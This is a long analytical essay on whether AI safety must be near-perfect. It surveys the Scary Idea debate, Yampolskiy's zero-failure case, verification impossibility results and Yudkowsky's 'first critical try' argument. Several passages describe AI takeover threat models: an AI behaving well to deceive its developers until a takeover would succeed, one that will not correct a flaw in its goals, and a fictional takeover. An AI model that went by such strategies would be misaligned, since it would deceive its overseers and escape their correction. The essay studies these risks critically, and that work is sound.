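# Whether One Design Error Could Make Advanced AI Catastrophic, and Whether AI Safety Must Be Near-Perfect

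## The question and the three claims inside it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, and one of its oldest disputes is over how good that work has to be. Some researchers think a single serious mistake in a sufficiently powerful AI system could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. If these researchers are right, that method won't work for such a system, and the safety work has to be close to perfect or right the first time. Others think imperfect safeguards can be enough, or that the danger is much smaller or less urgent than these researchers believe.

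The worry is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The work of preventing harm is mostly called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or at least not act against human interests.

### How a trained system can go wrong

Programmers write a training program that produces a modern AI system, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. The system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts each weight slightly to shrink the gap. After enough repetitions the network can do the task, though nobody has written down how it does it.

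A language model is first trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes two ways to use the trained model for a particular task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on that task, which is much quicker than the initial training. Prompting describes the task in the model's input without changing its weights. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward score. That score is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want.

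"Design error" can mean several kinds of mistake. The objective can be wrong. A company that rewards a tutoring program for the minutes pupils spend on it may get a program that keeps them busy and teaches them little. The training data can be flawed, as when a medical model learns from the patients of one unusual hospital. A software bug in the training program can reward wrong answers. Long after training, a user can give a faulty instruction, such as telling an AI agent to free up disk space without saying which files matter. Someone can also leave out a safeguard, such as a spending limit for an agent with access to a company's bank account. A programmer can find a software bug by reading the code, but identifying a system's goal from its weights is far harder, so developers mostly have to infer it from what the system does.

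### Three claims that do not imply one another

The no-recovery claim is that once AI passes some level of capability, nobody can correct a severe enough failure.

The fragility claim is that a small error in an AI's goals or design can produce a very large loss. Similarly, someone who mistypes one digit of an account number may send a month's rent to a stranger.

The zero-failure claim is that AI safety is adequate only if no serious failure ever happens, just as a babysitter has failed if a toddler gets into the garden pond on even one day of the year.

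These views are easy to confuse because people who hold one often hold the others, but they are distinct. If a sealed bottle of water from a shop contains poison, one sip may kill, and nothing can undo that. People still drink bottled water, and reasonably so, because such poisoning is very rare. If one bottle in a billion held a fatal dose, someone who drank a bottle a day for fifty years would have about one chance in 55,000 of dying from it. If one in a thousand did, the average drinker would last under three years. The harm is irreversible in both cases and only the probability differs, so no-recovery does not imply zero-failure. It does not imply fragility either, because a slightly smudged label or a loose cap does the drinker no harm.

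The misdirected rent is the reverse case. A tiny slip sent all of the money to the wrong place, yet the bank may well get it back, and a payment system can tolerate thousands of such slips a year. Fragility therefore implies neither of the other two claims. The zero-failure standard does not require permanent harm, since an examination board may treat any leaked paper as intolerable even though it can set a new one. Nor does it require fragility, since the toddler reaches the pond because of a gross lapse, a gate open for a quarter of an hour, rather than a tiny error by the babysitter.

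One way to keep the claims apart is to write the risk as a product of three probabilities: that a serious error gets into a system and past the checks, that the error then grows into a disaster, and that nobody can reverse the disaster. If each is 10 per cent, the risk is one in a thousand, and if each is 90 per cent, it is about 73 per cent. Fragility raises the second probability and no-recovery raises the third, while the first needs separate evidence. The zero-failure claim is about how small the product must be. It needs a further premise, such as that the loss is so great that no achievable probability is low enough, or that small chances add up over enough systems and years.

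### The "Scary Idea"

The dispute took shape around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, but as Burden recounts, it later turned from building such systems to studying their dangers. It drew on the mathematician I. J. Good's earlier idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. A very fast explosion is called a "hard takeoff" or "foom". In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated whether AI could improve itself that quickly with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted it, in a long series of blog posts.

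Two years later Ben Goertzel named the Institute's view the "Scary Idea", and the name stuck. Goertzel was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. He knew the people at the Institute well, since it had helped to fund his OpenCog project in 2008 and he had held the title of the Institute's director of research. By 2010 commenters on his blog were telling him that OpenCog would kill everyone if it succeeded. Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, in the full text hosted by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, defines the Scary Idea as the view that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

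Goertzel agreed that AGI could, at worst, wipe out humanity. What he rejected was "highly likely". He had found no clear argument for it in print, so he pieced one together from conversations and online writings:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough and may quickly diverge into something with little respect for them.
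3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design will very probably yield a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

The premise about values contains the fragility claim, and the premise about takeoff contains much of the no-recovery claim. The call for proof comes close to the zero-failure claim. Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense given the premises, but he accepted hardly any of them. He found the point about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring empathy. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed over the centuries and already take many forms. In his view, a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a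 highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view on what would follow a takeoff. He expected experiments with early systems to show which features matter.

He also doubted that anyone could deliver the proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on physics, which scientists keep revising. "Friendliness" is too vague and shifting to write down as a mathematical goal. He also suspected that any system that achieves high intelligence with a realistic amount of computing power will be somewhat unpredictable. In his IEET essay, he therefore recommended building artificial toddlers and robot butlers first, studying their ethics along with their cognition, and then deciding whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the rest.

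### How defenders replied

A long argument followed on Less Wrong, a forum where many of the Institute's supporters wrote. One reader thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry about values. In this reader's view, the main problem was getting roughly human values into a machine at all, which is harder than most AGI programmers think, and the risk of those values drifting afterward was a lesser concern.

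Much of the rest was about testing, on which Goertzel's whole programme depends. Several participants explained that a test run of software capable of a hard takeoff could itself be the disaster, so developers would have to find the dangerous mistakes without running the code. One compared this to medicine. Nobody demands a formal proof that a new drug is harmless, because researchers can try it on rats. If trying it on rats could poison every living thing, and most possible drugs were poisonous, the demand would be reasonable. That seems right, but it depends entirely on the takeoff premise. A critic in the thread found it odd to suppose that people could build an intelligent machine but not a test harness to hold it. Developers have since run and tested a great many AI systems without ending the world. That is evidence against fearing every test run, but much weaker evidence about tests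 of systems far more capable than their testers.

In a related exchange, participants debated whether a self-improving AI would have to be free of bugs from the moment it first ran. One defender called it "hubris verging on sheer insanity" to assume that people could manage this, given how badly they do with accounting software. A critic asked whether the machine could fix its own bugs in a controlled ascent. The reply was that it could fix only some of them, because it would not want to fix a bug in its goals. This is probably the best point in the thread, because it gives a reason why one kind of design error, the wrong goal, might remain even if the AI can repair the others.

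Some participants took neither side. One pointed to the wide range of options between building an AI in the hope that it works out and waiting for a complete proof. This participant thought such a proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program, but that working toward one was still worthwhile because AI researchers at the time mostly published everything and took no precautions. Another warned that too much rigour lets a less careful team finish first.

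Other defenders argued from expected value, the sum of each outcome's worth times its probability. Goertzel had written that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. One reply used made-up numbers, counting a stop to work on safety theory as zero, successful AI development as plus one, and the end of humanity as minus one million. If the Scary Idea implies a 1 per cent chance of the end, and Goertzel allows only a 1 per cent chance that the Scary Idea is right, going ahead still has an expected value of about minus 99. Another commenter thought the 1 per cent estimate was 100 to 1,000 times too high. If the combined probability is 100 times lower, going ahead roughly breaks even, and if it is 1,000 times lower, going ahead is the better choice. Nobody in the thread had a way to choose among these figures, so the calculation mainly shows how much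 the answer depends on the probability that Goertzel had asked for.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel put the demand to the Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. He called the point about random minds irrelevant because nobody proposed to build one. He proposed to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human architecture, and then to raise it with care. When he said so to people at the Institute, he recalled, they retreated to the position that some risk remained and it was better to be safe than sorry. He asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write up whatever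 he still believed after trying to formalise it.

A commenter below the dialogue thought the argument was simple and summarized it. In their version, a hard takeoff makes the AI immensely powerful, and its goals become fixed in the process. The results are horrible unless those goals include everything humans value and are "just right in every respect", and an AI has little chance of arriving at human values by itself. This version is an improvement because it needs no random draw, but it puts the fragility claim in its most extreme form and assumes the fast takeoff that Goertzel doubted.

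*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses a premise missing from the 2010 list, that AIs with very different final goals would share certain intermediate goals, such as protecting themselves and gathering resources. Goertzel expected this only where separate AIs compete for resources. Muehlhauser replied that the argument had never depended on such competition.

People continued to dispute whether catastrophe was likely or only possible. An economist writing at Econlib (2016) told Yudkowsky that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to fear AI, since no species is automatically nice, including humanity. The economist said the argument required only a non-trivial chance that AIs would be dangerously un-nice. The economist found that weaker premise plausible, but only because many governments will make un-nice AIs on purpose, and thought the prospect no scarier than the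 un-nice governments that already exist. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made their case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel argued in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that the book repeated the old leap from "we can't rule it out" to "almost certainly". He added that real AI minds will come from a very biased sample, because their makers start them off with some version of human values. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defended their own AI work against critics who say it will destroy the world. They complained, as Goertzel had fifteen years earlier, that there was no standard argument to answer, though they allowed that Yudkowsky and Soares's book came closest.

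The field is now divided among four positions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats advanced AI as a security problem in which a single breach may be catastrophic, and concludes that no serious failure is tolerable. Yudkowsky holds that humanity gets only one attempt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of that name, Aaronson sums up Yudkowsky's warning as an AI killing everyone in pursuit of "whatever strange goal it ended up with". Advocates of defence in depth would stack several imperfect safeguards, so that a failure has to get past all of them to do harm. A varied group of sceptics, including Goertzel, thinks that the people giving the warnings overstate the danger, its urgency, or both.

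## The case that no failure at all can be tolerated

Roman Yampolskiy, who works on computer security at the University of Louisville, starts from how his field measures success. A bank that cuts successful break-ins from a hundred a year to ten has done well, and it can recover from those ten by refunding the victims, issuing new cards and fixing the security hole. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that with a superintelligence, one failure could be an existential catastrophe, so the only acceptable number is zero. They add what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security, which is that every security system eventually fails, and anyone whose system has held so far should "just wait longer". If adequate safety means zero failures and every system eventually fails, nobody can make a superintelligence adequately safe.

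The "theorem" is a generalisation from history. The paper lists picked locks, escapes from supermax prisons, forged money and cracked codes, followed by a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016. In 1983 an early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack, and in 2015 a factory robot killed a man. The paper concludes from such cases that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. This rule is plausible, but it is broad enough to include a champion-level Go program that lost a single game, which is one of the timeline's entries. The list establishes that failures happen, but it can't establish how often, because it has no count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. The argument depends on whether the failure rate could be made extremely low.

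The other doubtful step is the claim that a superintelligence is either safe and controlled or it isn't, with no partial success. The paper compares the problem with making a human being safe. Laws, religion, education and punishment have never produced a perfectly safe person, and the best anyone can hope for is to keep bad behaviour to a level society can survive. The comparison is meant to discourage, but society has survived without perfectly safe people. It supports Yampolskiy only if we also assume that a superintelligence would have far more power than any person has had, and would use it after a single lapse.

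In 2016 Yampolskiy and his co-author saw no conceivable way to enforce a ban on AGI, since cheap hardware might let someone build the first one in a garage. They instead recommended narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, which they thought could supply most of the benefits. Yampolskiy still favours narrow tools, but his position on a ban has changed. In 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Roman Yampolskiy: Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, he said the only way to win this game is "not to play it". The notes to a 2026 episode of The Great Simplification, *Don't Build Gods*, list among the topics a permanent ban, rather than a pause, modelled on the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.

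Yampolskiy (2022) also extends his case for impossibility in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He complains that researchers spend money on controlling advanced AI although nobody has shown that the problem has a solution. He analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also handle every easier case. That reasoning is sound, but a proof that the worst case can't be controlled wouldn't settle the easier ones. Yampolskiy allows that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations. A program that plays noughts and crosses, for instance, can be checked completely. The best outcome he expects for advanced AI is "safer AI", which he considers insufficient when humanity is at stake.

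On the podcast he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a bug on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the interview into numbered premises, lists this comparison under definitions. That seems right, since no known law of nature rules out a machine that stays safe in the way that conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. The other premises are more substantial: no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, and a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere in the world, where no guarantee about the original would cover them.

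Fridman objected that getting a model to do something unintended is a long way from getting it to kill billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage from today's failures is limited by what today's systems can do, and will grow with capability. He explains how large the worst outcome could be, but not what share of bugs would lead to it, and most bugs in most software don't lead to the worst possible outcome.

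Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance that AGI destroys civilisation at 99.99 per cent, with many more nines, and Yampolskiy told Info-Tech Research Group that the chance of a "perpetual safety machine" is close to zero. The notes from The Great Simplification describe his 99 per cent figure as a claim of impossibility, not a calibrated forecast. If so, it shouldn't be averaged with other people's forecasts, because its credibility depends entirely on the impossibility argument behind it.

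### What the impossibility results prove

Part of that argument is mathematical. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* to an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must approve each one before it runs. The programs must never perform one forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe.

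Any program that searches for the answer to a puzzle and stops if it finds one can be given a final line that opens the safe. The new program obeys the rule exactly when the search goes on forever. A gatekeeper that could recognize every safe program could therefore recognize every endless search, which Turing's result rules out. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was unresolved when the paper appeared.

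Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the safety rule, but no amount of watching proves that a program never will. For two other rules, that a program's output must not depend on a secret and that it must eventually answer every request, observation can't in general show either that a program follows the rule or that it breaks it. A longer rulebook for checking programs doesn't solve this, because any sound rulebook fails to recognize some safe program of roughly its own length. A time limit makes every case decidable, but a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take nearly as long as the programs themselves.

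*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further. It uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, and related limits in logic to argue that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable for a fixed AGI. It argues that the same obstacle arises if the AGI modifies itself or if a more capable AI does the checking. If the checkers settle for a practical, bounded scheme, it argues that some evasion always remains possible, though this does not establish how likely evasion is.

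These results assume programs that can express any computation, with no fixed bound on time or memory. More importantly, they apply to a verifier that must give the right answer for every program, which checkers used in practice don't have to do. As Pérez-Acle points out, the checker that screens extensions to an operating system's kernel admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. The only drawback is that it rejects some safe programs too, but such tests can reject many. On exhaustive sets of tiny machine models, the crudest such test admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones when each model had three states, and 47.3 per cent when it had five.

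Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs among the shortest and 30.2 per cent of those among the longest. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the entire collection, and at 128 steps it missed none. Pérez-Acle also wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. Each program computed what its gatekeeper would decide and did the opposite. Every gatekeeper that took a shortcut failed every time against the program written to defeat it.

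Yampolskiy can fairly say that the second experiment is the one that matters, since a misaligned superintelligence would be an opponent and not a random draw. But even a clever opponent can't trick a sound gatekeeper into approving an unsafe program, at least under the rule as written. So the mathematics shows that people who insist on proof must give up some useful systems, but it leaves open whether the systems they could still approve would be worth having. It doesn't show that every powerful system must be unsafe, or even that nobody could prove a particular one safe.

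### What a proof of safety could cover

Some researchers embrace that trade and want to build only AI that comes with a proof. Their programme extends formal verification, in which engineers state a property of a system in mathematical language and a computer checks a proof that the system has it. The system's builder, human or machine, has to supply the proof. Checking a proof is routine even though finding it may take enormous effort, so a small, trusted checker could in principle vet the work of an untrusted AI.

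Such a proof needs mathematical descriptions of the system, its surroundings, and what must not happen, and it covers only what they describe. Suppose engineers prove that the controller of a robot arm never orders a speed above one metre a second. The proof holds for every input, including ones nobody thought to test, so it offers far more than testing can. It does not cover a worn brake or a technician who rewires the motor. And if one metre a second is fast enough to break a child's wrist, the arm is dangerous even though the proof is valid.

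For a superintelligence, the hardest part is likely to be describing what must not happen. A rule against disempowering humanity is much harder to write down than a rule against calling a certain function, which was also Goertzel's objection to proofs of friendliness. Pérez-Acle is careful to treat the forbidden action in the theorem as a specified event, not a model of harm. He advises people who write such rules to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can confirm that. This helps with audit trails and permissions, but it doesn't help much with the outcome people fear most.

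Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expected proofs to be only probabilistic in the end, while supporters of safer designs leave that question open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" to help human researchers. It lists questions for that AI to work on, including whether anyone can design an assuredly safe superintelligent agent and whether the assurance could be hard or only probabilistic. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the demand for proof, even though they are alarmed about AI.

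### "Good enough"

If AI safety can't be proven, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. For the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt asked Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, whether the size of the danger called for essentially perfect solutions. Leike answered that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that where the bar lies depends on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if an intelligence explosion came before any strong solution, Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question."

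Leike is right that the choice is between degrees of risk, but that answer is rather empty without a number, or at least some way to tell whether a system meets the bar.

Hunt also reports a second conversation, with Yampolskiy. Hunt thinks imperfect safety work does harm by encouraging people to build AI. Yampolskiy thought it might be better than nothing, perhaps raising the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt suggested that the shift was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and Yampolskiy replied, "So you're telling me there's a chance." The reply was a joke, but valuing a move from 1 per cent to 2 per cent means comparing degrees of safety, which fits poorly with Yampolskiy's 2022 statement that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where existential harm is possible.

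Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Under American and European aviation rules, any single kind of failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. With about a hundred reactors, that allows roughly one such accident a century, which a country can tolerate because it would survive the accident. In 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. Over 1,000 years, that comes to about one in 100,000.

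A limit like Russell's is demanding but not zero, so a developer could in principle meet it. Showing that the limit has been met is harder. Aviation engineers have records from vast numbers of flights and can test parts until they break. Nobody has a comparable record for systems that could take over the world, and a developer who can't tell a 1 per cent risk from a one-in-a-million risk can't show that it has met any such limit.

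### Whether small risks add up to certainty

The strongest part of Yampolskiy's argument may be the word "eventually". If the yearly chance of a fatal failure is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.1 per cent a year, that is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. However small p is, the chance approaches certainty over a long enough period.

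Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that people's ability to detect and disable hostile AI must be near-perfect over thousands of years, because small risks accumulate. To keep the total risk under 1 per cent for 1,000 years, a constant yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 100,000.

The formula assumes that p stays the same. Suppose instead that it starts at 1 per cent, ten times higher than before, and falls smoothly, halving every ten years. The yearly risks then add up to a finite sum, and the chance of ever failing is about 14 per cent, with half of that in the first decade. A 14 per cent chance of losing everything is appalling, but it calls for a different policy than certain failure would. Most of the danger comes early, whereas under a constant risk the distant future dominates the total. Cutting the starting risk to 0.01 per cent would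 bring the total down to about 0.15 per cent.

The assumption of independence matters almost as much. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system has a hidden flaw, and the flaw would have a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster each year, the risk in the first year is 0.1 per cent, as in the first example. Over 1,000 years the risk is only 10 per cent, because a system that starts without the flaw never has it. Some of our uncertainty about AI is surely uncertainty about lasting facts like this, and compounding it every year overstates the long-term risk.

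*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the falling-risk condition in general form. An AI proposes a series of changes to itself, and a safety gate accepts or rejects each one. The gate has a positive chance of never accepting a dangerous change only if its chances of accepting one at each step add up to a finite total. A gate could meet this condition by rejecting everything, so the paper also requires it to keep accepting useful changes indefinitely. If the gate fails either condition, dangerous changes accumulate or improvement stops.

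Even when the yearly risks add up to infinity, which makes disaster eventually certain, it can remain unlikely for a very long time. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the chance of disaster is about 7 per cent over 1,000 years and 13 per cent over a million. "Every security system will eventually fail" could be true of such a system and have very little practical importance.

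Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that the risk will fall far enough. They argue that safety techniques rely on people, switches and regulations that can fail, which limits how reliable the techniques can be. New capabilities also bring dangers that the old techniques don't address. Using AI to make AI safer helps, but progress will be uneven, and a few bad stretches may be enough for a catastrophe. They also suspect that developers who succeed in making their systems safe will go on to build more powerful ones, raising the risk again. These are good reasons to think that the risk won't fall on its own, but they don't show that it can't fall, since that partly depends on whether developers choose to keep raising capability.

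The same arithmetic applies to the remedy, a permanent ban on superintelligence, which has to hold every year against every government and private developer. If the chance that somebody breaks it is 0.1 per cent a year, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 years. A ban might well still have the lowest risk of any option, and it would buy time. But someone who rejects safety engineering because it must eventually fail can't recommend a ban without comparing the two rates of failure, and making that comparison means giving up the zero-failure standard.

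### Whether safety work makes the fall worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) accept for the sake of argument that failure is certain, and conclude that safety measures could make it worse. They imagine a rock climber who is bound to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so a kind onlooker should refuse it and let her break an ankle now rather than fall from higher up later. AI safety measures could similarly prevent small failures and let developers carry on to more powerful systems, so that the first big failure comes when the AI can do more damage.

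The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Locking a front door doesn't make burglars stronger, for example, and sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous later. The paper presents the argument partly as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but few will accept the conclusion, and asks people who work on AI safety which premise they reject.

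An optimist rejects the first claim. Those who think no failure can be tolerated answer that cutting the number of disasters isn't enough, because the longer a disaster takes to come, the bigger it will be. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they doubt that it can, because precision is harder than destruction. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while doing damage requires no aim.

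That may be so, but if failure is not certain, the conclusion no longer follows automatically. It depends on the expected harm. Suppose a failure that kills 10,000 people is certain without safety measures, and that with them a failure would be ten times as deadly. If the measures cut the probability of failure to 50 per cent, the expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 50,000, and the measures were a mistake. If they cut it to 5 per cent, the expected deaths fall to 5,000. The argument is therefore a useful warning about weak measures that inspire a lot of confidence, but it works against safety work in general only if failure is certain.

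A second reply is to reduce the harm when an AI fails, for instance by limiting how far the damage can spread. The authors think that undoing damage is even harder than preventing it, and that a measure that delays failure may make the eventual harm worse. They make an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to a cliff, which make a climber less likely to fall and provide something to grab during a fall. They concede that such measures could be a great idea. Much practical safety work probably aims both to make failure less likely and to limit the harm if it happens.

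Others object to the focus on the first failure. The paper itself gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, yet anyone would save it. The paper responds that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will come regardless, and that a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one. To the objection that people may learn from a failure, it answers that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. That answer is too quick, because the objection is that what people learn from the first fall could change how the second climb goes.

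In the Less Wrong discussion of the paper, one reader conceded that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods. Another objected that the main safety measure under discussion was to pause or halt AI development, and that the image of the climber fits this very badly. The second objection seems right, because talking the climber down is also a safety measure and doesn't take her any higher. Yampolskiy's ban is a measure of that kind, and the paper lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies its argument might support.

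The remaining worry is that a successful safety technology could prevent a useful warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an AI that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is frightened and development continues, until a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to use an accident or near miss to secure a ban. In a reply to critics, they stressed that this means preparing for accidents and does not support causing them. The proposal also depends on accidents leading to bans, which they have not always done. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended passenger airship travel, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal, and they keep getting bigger.

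## The case that humanity gets only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Yampolskiy, want to stop the development of superintelligence, but for a different reason. Yampolskiy argues that even an excellent safety record must eventually end. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone because its makers will understand it too poorly to get it right, which would leave nobody to try again.

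Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The 2025 book has a chapter called "A Cursed Problem", which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises as a comparison with other unforgiving kinds of engineering: defects in a space probe often show only after launch, a runaway reaction in a nuclear reactor can happen faster than its operators can respond, and a computer's defences have to hold against an intelligent attacker. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), largely because he thought people kept misunderstanding the argument.

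### Why practice on weaker AI might not carry over

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The solutions may even be simple. For decades, most neural networks used an S-shaped function to set how strongly each unit responds to its input. A much simpler rule, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones alone, works far better in networks with many layers. Researchers had decades to find this rule, and networks that performed badly in the meantime did no harm.

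With a superintelligence, a failed attempt could be the last. Developers can experiment safely on an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone. They can watch it lie or cheat, train it to stop, and check whether the training worked. They can't do that with an AI strong enough to kill everyone, because the failure they most need to learn from would leave no survivors. So the methods that keep a powerful AI safe have to be developed on weaker ones and still work in conditions that nobody has tested. Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the first time humanity relies on an AI not to take over even though it could.

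A more powerful AI can gain more by misbehaving. A weak AI that reasons correctly will see that it can't defeat humanity, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A patient thief would repay the ten dollars to get a chance to steal the billion.

Other problems may not exist at all in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. He supposes, for lack of better information, that this problem appears about as early as the average one, so around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs had started deceiving their programmers. The figure is a guess not based on data, but the worry doesn't depend on the exact fraction. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early,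 in the laboratory, and Yudkowsky agrees that this would help. But it would be enough only if they foresaw every problem that could be lethal, produced each one in a realistic form, and found solutions that still worked on an actual superintelligence.

Yudkowsky argues that building only weak, safe AI would do nothing to prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. In 2022 he guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He concluded that the first developer would have to use its AI for some act drastic enough to stop the rest, and that any AI capable of such an act would be dangerous. This step of the argument is weaker than the others, because it assumes that governments won't stop the competitors themselves. He thought then that an agreement among the powerful would only buy time unless progress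 in both hardware and software halted worldwide. The book now calls for something close to that. Kraus describes the proposal as a treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. If the treaty held, nobody would need the drastic act, but anyone who later built a superintelligence would still face a first critical try.

The argument doesn't depend on the hard takeoff that Goertzel doubted. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their concerns apply whether progress is fast or slow. They suspect that machine intelligence jumps at certain thresholds, but call this a guess. Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, sets off the catastrophe when its abilities are not far beyond those of humans.

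Kraus finds this unsatisfying. If capabilities grow step by step, he sees no clear reason to expect a sharp division between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to wipe out humanity. Without that division, each generation could help make the next one safe. I think there is a partial answer.

A choice can change abruptly even when what it depends on changes smoothly. Someone planning a robbery may wait for months as the number of guards gradually falls, then act on the first night the odds look good. An AI's behaviour could change on the day it judges that a takeover would work, with no jump in its abilities. But it might misjudge and act too early, which would give its developers a warning and another chance.

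### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

*Irretrievability* illustrates the argument with three historical failures. By 1982 the Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years and its battery was deteriorating. No technician could reach it, but its designers had foreseen that it might need repairs and built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November controllers sent an update to change how far the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, and controllers never regained contact.

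Yudkowsky is arguing against the hope that people will simply correct a superintelligence if it goes wrong. A repair channel is one more part that can break. The lander's antenna let people send it fixes, but the lander was still physically out of reach, so they couldn't repair it once that channel broke. Wings keep an aeroplane up, he writes, but they don't repeal gravity. An AI's willingness to accept retraining might play the same role as the antenna, and an error that damaged that willingness would be hard to fix by retraining.

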